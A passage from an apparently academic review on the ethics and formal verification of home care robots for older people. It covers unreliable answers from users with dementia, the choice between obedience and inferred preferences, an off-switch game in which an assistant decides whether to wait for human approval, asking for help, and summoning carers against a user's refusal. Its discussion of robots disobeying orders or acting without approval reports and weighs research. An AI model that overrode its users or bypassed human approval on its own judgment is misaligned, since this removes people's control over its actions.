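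People with dementia can still give some useful answers. For *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) interviewed 14 carers and practitioners, who said that disorientation comes and goes, even within short intervals. They recognised it from patterns such as repeated questions or waiting for a meal at the wrong time. A robot could use such signs to judge how far to trust an answer at that moment, instead of discounting everything the person says because of a diagnosis. Asking again may do harm, however, because a question such as "Are you sure you're dressed?" also corrects the person, and five of the professionals warned about the emotional risks of correcting people.

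Other people can make an answer unreliable too. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a systematic review, lists pressure on older people to accept a robot, for instance from relatives who want to spend less time on care, and pressure from the robot itself. A user who says "I don't mind" with her daughter beside her may be trying to avoid an argument, so the robot should ask again in private.

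A wish to please has a similar effect. In Marie's scenario, she always tells the nurse that she is moving around more, although she ignores the robot's prompts to walk. The wording of a question can help a little. "You're dressed, aren't you?" encourages the user to say yes, whereas "What are you wearing?" gives the user a reason to look.

### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

Even a clear order may not be what the user would want if she thought about it. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared a robot that always follows orders with one that treats each order as evidence of the person's preferences and then takes the action that best satisfies them. In their model, the person knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. They measured the second robot's advantage as

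Δ = the expected value of (what its action is worth to her − what following her order would have been worth).

They proved that if the robot has a correct model of the person and makes the best use of the evidence, Δ is never negative, and it is positive unless her orders are always best. But Δ is zero whenever the robot obeys her, so it gains this advantage only by disobeying.

The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that simply followed orders. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they needed to, but still had an advantage. Suppose a woman tells her robot to open her curtains at eight every morning so that her neighbour knows she is all right. A robot whose model includes only daylight and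 privacy may decide on a dark morning that the order is a mistake.

Milli and colleagues proposed a test of whether a robot's model of a person is adequate. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often its own method, given only a single order, would have led it to follow that order. If the model is adequate, the method would have followed nearly all of them. Otherwise the robot is probably missing something and should keep obeying. They advised designers to err on the side of obedience until robots have better models of people. This is sensible for most household tasks, but the robot would also obey a harmful order among the first ten, such as one to open the curtains while a user is undressed.

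In this model, the person makes random mistakes but knows every fact the robot knows. A later paper, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), drops the assumption about knowledge. In its game, an AI assistant can act, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. If the person knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant loses nothing by always waiting. If the assistant knows everything the person knows, it loses nothing by never waiting.

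When a person and an assistant each know something the other doesn't, it can be a mistake for the assistant to always wait. In one example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which kind of code it has obtained. The four combinations of version and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
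|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person does best to approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only for modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which the best assistant waits less often when the person has more information, or when the assistant has less.

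Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the side that receives the information can make the decision. The user knows whether she minds being seen, and the robot knows that a neighbour is outside. The care robot could therefore ask a better question, such as "You're in your underwear and your neighbour is in the garden. Shall I still open the curtains?" She would then have all the facts she needs. But the proof assumes that she is perfectly rational and that asking has no downside. Someone with dementia may not be able to use the warning, and Garber and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the original argument for deferring also depends on asking having no downside.

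### How robots decide when to ask

A robot rarely has a table of values for deciding when a question is worthwhile. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that doesn't need one. A language model lists four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five. If someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal, the model may give high scores to both choices.

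The robot then uses a statistical method called *conformal prediction* to make a shortlist. The researchers ran the model on 400 examples and recorded the score it gave the correct step in each. If 85 per cent of those scores were at least 0.3, a robot with a target success rate of 85 per cent would keep every step scoring 0.3 or more, apart from a small statistical adjustment to the cutoff. The robot carries out the step if only one remains, and asks the person to choose if there are several.

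The method guarantees the target rate, within a small statistical margin, if new tasks resemble the examples and the person answers correctly. The model's scores don't have to be accurate, because a worse model leads to longer shortlists and more questions. The researchers also assume that the robot describes the scene correctly and can carry out the step it chooses.

In a test of the method, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target of 75 per cent. The comparison method adds steps to the shortlist until their combined score passes a threshold.

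| | Conformal prediction | Combined-score threshold | Never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 74% | 72% | 38% |
| Steps on which the robot asked | 58% | 72% | 0% |
| Tasks in which it asked at least once | 92% | 100% | 0% |

Across the experiments, conformal prediction reduced the need for help by 10 to 24 per cent. The robot still asked for help in almost every sorting task, which would be exhausting at home.

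The method also does not account for how bad a mistake would be. If the model scores "open the curtains" at 0.8 and "keep them closed" at 0.2, a robot with a cut-off of 0.3 opens them without asking, although a reliable answer would be worth 3.2 points. Designers could set a higher target for curtains than for teacups, which would lower the cut-off and make the robot ask. The guarantee also holds only on average across tasks, so a robot could meet its target overall and still fail one confused resident most of the time.

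Later methods take more account of the person answering. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot that estimates how likely someone is to help and asks less after refusals. In one trial, two refusals in a row reduced the estimate to 5 per cent. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors, the person agreed to its next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80 per cent. A care robot could similarly learn that a user dislikes questions, but it would still need to know whether she was dressed.

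He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, tested robots that helped simulated people over several days. At each hourly step, the robot could ask about the person's goal, then about the particular task, until it ran out of questions. Robots that could ask generally gave better help than those that only guessed, especially in open-ended tasks. The robot that asked most often was very accurate at individual tasks but worse at identifying people's goals. Two robots trained to decide when to ask did well at both with fewer questions. He and colleagues scored the balance as

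U = accuracy / (1 + the average number of questions per step).

This measure gives every question the same penalty and every mistake the same weight. In the curtain example, the user is dressed 80 per cent of the time after an alarm. A robot that always opened the curtains would score 0.8, and one that always asked and never made a mistake would score 0.5. The measure therefore ranks the first robot higher, even though it would expose the user after one alarm in five.

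A robot has to send some questions to someone outside the room. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) notes that earlier systems could choose more specific wording when a short request would be ambiguous, but didn't account for how people who know different amounts about the scene respond to the same request. A nurse in the room may understand "Can I open the curtains?", while a remote supervisor needs to know who is in the room and what that person is wearing, and telling the supervisor reveals these details to another person.

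### Calling a carer against the user's wishes

*Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) reports how the focus groups that discussed Marie responded to a harder case. Louis, who is 75, falls about once a week and can usually get up with his robot's help. Once he couldn't, and he lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law, who looked after him while he recovered, want the robot to alert them as soon as he falls. Louis refuses because he doesn't want them rushing round when he can usually get up.

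The 21 groups, in France, the Netherlands and the UK, included older people, relatives and professional carers. The predominant view in every group was that the robot should summon help after a fall, whatever the user wanted. Most participants supported a compromise that gave Louis time to get up before the robot raised the alarm. He could choose the delay within narrow limits, and perhaps whom to alert, but he couldn't turn the alarm off. One professional carer called alerts the bare minimum for continuing to support him at home.

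Others give more weight to the user's decision. Liedo (2024), in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, argues that home robots should never override competent older people's choices for their own good. Many of the older participants took a similar view of Marie's case, where the danger was smaller, and one said of older people that "if they say no it should be no". In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, older participants rated control over the robot, including the ability to switch it off, as more important than caregivers did.

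Defenders of the alarm can reply that no one's freedom is unlimited. *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots* makes this point when answering the worry that robots will disregard people's autonomy to prevent harm, such as a fall from a chair. Louis's choice also affects his daughters-in-law. Draper and Sorell think that people who depend on others' goodwill have a reason not to make avoidable demands on it. This may give Louis a good reason to accept the alarm, but it is less clear that it entitles a robot to impose one.

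Some participants avoided the conflict by assuming that the user had agreed to the robot's rules before it arrived. Such an agreement is weak support if his only alternative was a care home. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) also notes that consent is rarely a one-time event, because people's cognition changes, and so do the staff and visitors. It treats the right to refuse, pause or mute a device as part of privacy.

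The delay has a further advantage, because the robot learns something by waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Louis manages to get up after nine falls in ten, and that 95 per cent of those times he is up within ten minutes. Just after a fall, the robot's credence that he can't get up is 0.1. If he is still on the floor after ten minutes, it is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69.

If he falls once a week, immediate alerts would call his family out 52 times a year, and delayed alerts seven or eight times. But with a delayed alert, he would wait ten minutes even with a broken hip. The robot could reduce this risk by asking at once whether he is hurt, and calling for help immediately if he doesn't reply.

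The compromise also fits Louis's reason for refusing, which is that he can usually get up. That reason doesn't apply when he can't. If he is unconscious, a robot that calls for help probably does what he would want. The disagreement is about what the robot should do if Louis is clear-headed, can't get up, and tells it not to call anyone. Most participants would have it call anyway, while on Liedo's view it should respect his decision.

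The choice is harder when the robot can't tell whether the user understands the danger. Ten of the 14 people whom Akinrintoyo and Salomons interviewed wanted a robot to involve a carer in some cases of disorientation but not all, such as when there was a safety risk or the situation was uncertain. One mental health practitioner thought it would be much better if the robot could persuade someone to go back to bed without disturbing the carer. All 14 were carers or practitioners, and people with dementia might disagree about when to involve a carer.

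## What formal checking proves when beliefs may be wrong

Formal verification uses logic to show that a property holds in every case that a model of the robot allows, whereas testing covers only the cases that someone tried. Engineers can use verification to find faults in a set of ethical rules or to prove that a program follows its rules. They can also attach a separate program that makes the finished robot follow the rules while it runs. These methods all concern what the robot does with its beliefs, and none shows that the beliefs are true. A care robot with a fully verified curtain rule can therefore still expose its user if it acts on a false belief.

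### Faults in a set of rules

SLEEC rules that look sensible individually can conflict. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines the faults a set of rules can have in terms of *traces*. A trace is one possible history of the robot. It lists events, such as a request, with the time of each event and the sensor readings at that time. A set of rules permits some traces and forbids the rest. The examples below are adapted from that paper.

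| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Removing the rule would permit nothing new | "Open within 30 minutes of a dressed user's request", when other rules already require a signal at once and opening within 20 minutes of the signal |
| Vacuous conflict | Whenever the rule applies, the robot must break some rule | "Open within 30 minutes of the request" and "Do not open within 40 minutes of the request" |
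| Situational conflict | The robot must break some rule, but only after certain events | The robot has 30 minutes left to open the curtains when a new request triggers a 30-minute ban on opening them |
| Over-restriction | The rules forbid something the robot should be able to do | The robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of the call, so it can't stay with the user for 30 minutes |
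| Insufficiency | The rules permit something they should prevent | "Open within 30 minutes if the user is dressed" doesn't forbid opening for an undressed user |

The tool LEGOS-SLEEC translates the rules into logic and searches for traces. To test a rule for redundancy, it looks for a trace that breaks that rule and obeys all the others. If it proves that none exists, the rule is redundant. To test for a vacuous conflict, it looks for a trace in which the rule applies and the robot obeys every rule. When the tool proves that no such trace exists in either test, it uses the proof to highlight the words in the rules that cause the problem, so a nurse can discuss the fault without reading any logic.

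Situational conflicts are harder to find because the tool must find a history after which every possible continuation breaks a rule. As a shortcut, it looks for a required action that other rules block for the entire time allowed. Any conflict it finds this way is real, but it can miss others, so finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

Feng and colleagues report 62 faults in 233 rules for nine systems, including care robots and a forest-protection drone. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) report 40 faults in what seems to be the same set of rules. That is one fault for every four to six rules, depending on the count. Kolyakov and colleagues also tried to make the tool's reports easier to use. For one conflict, the old report listed 15 sensor readings, of which people used three, and the new report listed only those three. Four people from different professions all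 resolved faults faster with the new reports, though each person worked on different cases with the old and new reports.

Engineers need precise, consistent and complete requirements before they can verify a system, as *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) points out, and what seems obviously reasonable to a person can be very hard to write as a requirement. The tool helps with consistency, but it can test completeness only against concerns that someone has thought of and written down correctly. In an example by Feng and colleagues, the formula for a "privacy concern" describes a request from a user who is *not* underdressed, and they later use the same formula for desirable behaviour. The tool will check a formula whether or not it expresses the intended concern.

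### What the tools found for the ALMI robot

ALMI is a prototype care robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home, for instance with cooking pasta. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* works through a few of its rules, including these two:

- If the smoke detector goes off, the robot calls emergency support within 2 minutes.
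- If the user is on the floor, the robot calls emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the user doesn't assent, in which case it must not call for 4 minutes.

One tool translates each rule into a process algebra, a notation for processes that react to events and, in this version, count time. A model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a model, then compares the rules in pairs. It found that the two rules conflict if a user falls and refuses help and the smoke detector then goes off. According to the paper, this happens when the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. With the times in the rules, however, an alarm after two and a half minutes would still leave the robot half a minute to call once the ban ended, so the conflict should arise only in the first two minutes.

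The paper's suggested repair cuts the ban to 1 minute, which always leaves the robot time to report a fire. But when there is no fire, it also allows the robot to call after a minute despite the user's refusal. An exception for fires would remove the conflict without weakening the refusal in other cases, and the paper describes the robot in operation as giving the smoke alarm priority over the ban. When the checker finds a conflict between two rules, people still have to decide which should take priority.

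LEGOS-SLEEC found a more dangerous fault. An unconscious person can't assent, so the rule forbids the robot to call for help when the person most needs it. In the repaired rule, the ban applies only if the user doesn't assent *and* is responsive. The robot then needs a way to judge responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply. If it mistakes a voice on the television for the user's answer, the ban applies and the robot no longer has a duty to call. The repair fixes the rule but makes it depend on another fact about the person that the robot may get wrong.

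The process-algebra tool can also check a design for the robot's software against the rules. In the paper's example, the design mistakenly lets the robot continue its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker returns a trace in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot calls for help five minutes later, a minute too late. Once a design passes, other tools can turn it into code automatically, which gives programmers fewer chances to introduce new mistakes.

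### Verifying the consequence engine

The consequence engine simulates each available action and chooses among them by their predicted outcomes. Because its choices depend on a simulator, it raises a different problem for verification. Dennis and colleagues rebuilt it in Java so that a model checker could explore every possible run. The real arena has infinitely many possible positions, so they replaced it with a 25-square grid with the hole in the centre. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two "humans" had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

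The checker proved that the robot always reached its destination. It couldn't prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. Dennis and colleagues therefore proved a weaker property for each human *h*. Writing □ for "always" and B for "the robot believes that", it is

□(B(*h* is in danger) ∧ B(there is a safe path to *h*)) → □¬B(*h* has fallen into the hole).

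They explain this as a guarantee that whenever the robot believes a human is in danger and that it can safely reach them, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in. They conclude that the engine keeps humans from harm if it can.

Because of the words "if it can", a robot that always stayed too far away to help anyone would still satisfy the guarantee. Dennis and colleagues also exported the model to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which calculates how likely each result is. The first human never fell, but the second fell with a probability of 0.71875. The guarantee still held for the second human because the robot had no safe path to them. The robot had caused this, since its first move was always to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, which put the hole in the way. The engine evaluates only one action ahead, so it doesn't avoid positions from which the robot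 will be unable to help.

The proof for both humans also depended on the grid, where the two happened never to be in danger and within the robot's reach at the same time. If they had been, the robot would have had to abandon one of them.

Dennis and colleagues then tested the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four predicted outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 altogether. The checker proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will make the human fall only if it predicts that every other action will too. It also proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will make the robot fall only if it predicts that every other action will make the human or the robot fall or involve the human in a collision.

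This result is more useful than the one on the grid because it shows that the engine follows its priorities whatever the simulator predicts. But if the simulator wrongly predicts that a human will stop before the hole, the engine may let them fall without violating anything the checker proved.

### Enforcing rules while the robot runs

Engineers can constrain what a robot does without verifying all of its software. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* describes a separate program, called an enforcer, that does this for the humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes. The robot's nine SLEEC rules cover exercise, meals, privacy and medical data. For example, if a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why they can't eat yet. If their glucose is low, it instead gives them an approved snack and informs the nurse.

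The enforcer monitors the conditions in the rules. When a condition changes, it works out which duties apply and sends them to the robot's task manager, which carries them out ahead of its planned tasks. The rules are in a separate file, so developers can update them without rewriting the robot's main software.

The researchers ran 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, and the enforcer selected the expected duty every time. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and never more than 104, a delay that a patient would hardly notice. In further tests, the rule engine's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but was still only about 15 milliseconds for 40 rules with two clauses each. The team also demonstrated one of the nine rules on a real humanoid robot.

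The perfect score is good evidence that the enforcer applies the rules as written, but not that the robot perceives patients correctly. The researchers supplied the conditions directly instead of having the robot perceive them, so none of the 750 cases could contain a false reading. If a patient's smartwatch failed to detect low glucose, the enforcer would make the robot refuse food to someone who urgently needed it.

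The test also couldn't show that the rules themselves were right, because the expected answers followed from the same rules. One rule has the robot remind a patient to eat, unless the patient is asleep, unless they are in REM sleep, unless they are at risk of hypoglycaemia, in which case the robot alerts the nurse. In the enforcer's logic, each exception counts only if all the earlier ones hold, so taken literally, the rule has the robot alert the nurse to the risk only if the patient is in REM sleep. A patient who is awake and at the same risk gets a reminder to eat. The designers may want other software to handle that case, as they do for severe physical problems during exercise, but the enforcer would score 750 out of 750 whether or not they had intended this.

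### Right given what the robot believes

In their 2025 paper, Townsend and colleagues describe an earlier verification framework as requiring a machine to choose an ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". The same qualification applies to the consequence engine and the enforcer. For the curtains, leaving out distress, the proved rule might be

□(B(the user is undressed) → the robot does not open the curtains).

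Suppose the user is undressed for 10 per cent of her requests, and the detector misses 10 per cent of those cases. In 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of all requests, the robot then wrongly believes she is dressed and opens the curtains. At three requests a day, or 1,095 a year, it exposes her about 11 times a year without breaking the rule.

These openings may be reasonable. When the poor detector used earlier raises no alarm, the robot's credence that the user is undressed is only 1/55. Opening the curtains is then right in the evidence-relative sense, although on those 11 occasions it is wrong in the fact-relative sense.

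The proved rule would still be true even if the detector never raised an alarm, because the robot would never believe that the user was undressed and the condition for keeping the curtains closed would never hold. The robot would then expose her about 110 times a year.

A better rule to prove is

□(the robot opens the curtains → B(the user is dressed)).

The two rules differ when the robot has no belief about whether the user is dressed, for instance because its camera has failed. The first then lets it open the curtains, and the second doesn't. Neither rule protects her if the robot wrongly believes she is dressed, and neither limits needless refusals. The poor detector raises false alarms in 36 of every 100 requests, which would lead to about 390 needless refusals a year.

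### Calculating how often the robot will be wrong

Probabilistic model checking can put a figure on these errors. Engineers describe the robot and the user as a set of states, with a probability for each step from one state to another. The checker then calculates the total probability of all the paths that lead to a bad result. In the curtain example, only one path leads to exposure: the user is undressed (probability *u*) and the detector misses it (probability *m*), so

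P(exposure per request) = *u* × *m*.

Multiplying two numbers doesn't require a model checker, but a realistic model might include repeated requests, changing light and questions to the user, and so have far too many paths to add up by hand.

Engineers can also work backwards from a limit. If a household will accept at most one exposure a year on average, *m* can be no more than 1/(1,095 × 0.1), or about 0.009, so the detector would have to catch more than 99 per cent of cases. If engineers know only that *u* is between 0.05 and 0.2 and *m* between 0.05 and 0.15, the rate is between 0.25 and 3 per cent, or roughly 3 to 33 exposures a year. That range may be too wide to help the household much, but giving a single figure would overstate what the engineers know.

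The answer depends on how accurate these probabilities are. PRISM's 0.71875 came from an assumed, not observed, 50 per cent chance that each "human" would step towards the hole. In that model both humans survive about 28 per cent of the time, whereas Winfield's physical robot saved both in only 3 of 33 runs. Dennis and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the much cruder environment in their model.

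For the curtains, engineers would need to know how often this user is undressed when she asks, and how often the detector misses this for people like her in rooms like hers. A miss rate measured on young volunteers in a bright laboratory might be far too low. They would also need to know whether the misses cluster. If the misses are independent, there is about a 19 per cent chance of at least one exposure in any week. If the detector fails mainly on dark winter afternoons, the yearly average may still be 11, but most of the exposures will fall within a few weeks.

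Collecting these data is difficult. To be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below 0.9 per cent, engineers would need about 330 trials with undressed people without a miss. Getting that many from one user at home would take about three years, and someone would have to check each time whether she was really undressed. Volunteers could take her place but might not resemble her.

### Locating the fault

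Defenders of verification can accept all this and reply that a proof helps engineers find out what went wrong. Dennis and Fisher distinguish between checking that a program implements its ethical rules correctly and using specific scenarios to check that the rules are the right ones. For example, they verified that a robot programmed with Asimov's laws would choose a task that broke the third law only if every other task broke the first or second. They acknowledge that this didn't show whether the laws matched what people value. In the smart home that refused to evacuate, the program applied the principle of double effect as intended, and the fault was in how the researchers had described the situation. Checking that the house always evacuates in a fire, by day or night, is meant to catch such mistakes before anyone is in danger.

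In the curtains example, a record of the robot's beliefs helps engineers trace a wrong verdict even without formal verification. If they have also verified the decision program for every combination of beliefs, and the robot runs that same program, they can rule it out as the cause. They can also replace the detector without proving the rule again.

Someone also has to translate sensor readings into the words of the rule, and that translation can be wrong even if the sensors work well and the rule is sound. In the rehabilitation robot's software, for example, a room is "too warm" at 26 °C or above, though a patient may feel ill at 25. The credence threshold for the curtains is part of this translation too. With the poor detector, an alarm raises the credence only to 0.2. If the threshold is 1/6, the robot refuses after an alarm and exposes the user about 11 times a year. If an engineer sets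 it at 0.5, which may look like the natural meaning of "believes", the detector and the proof stay the same, but the robot ignores every alarm and exposes her about 110 times a year.
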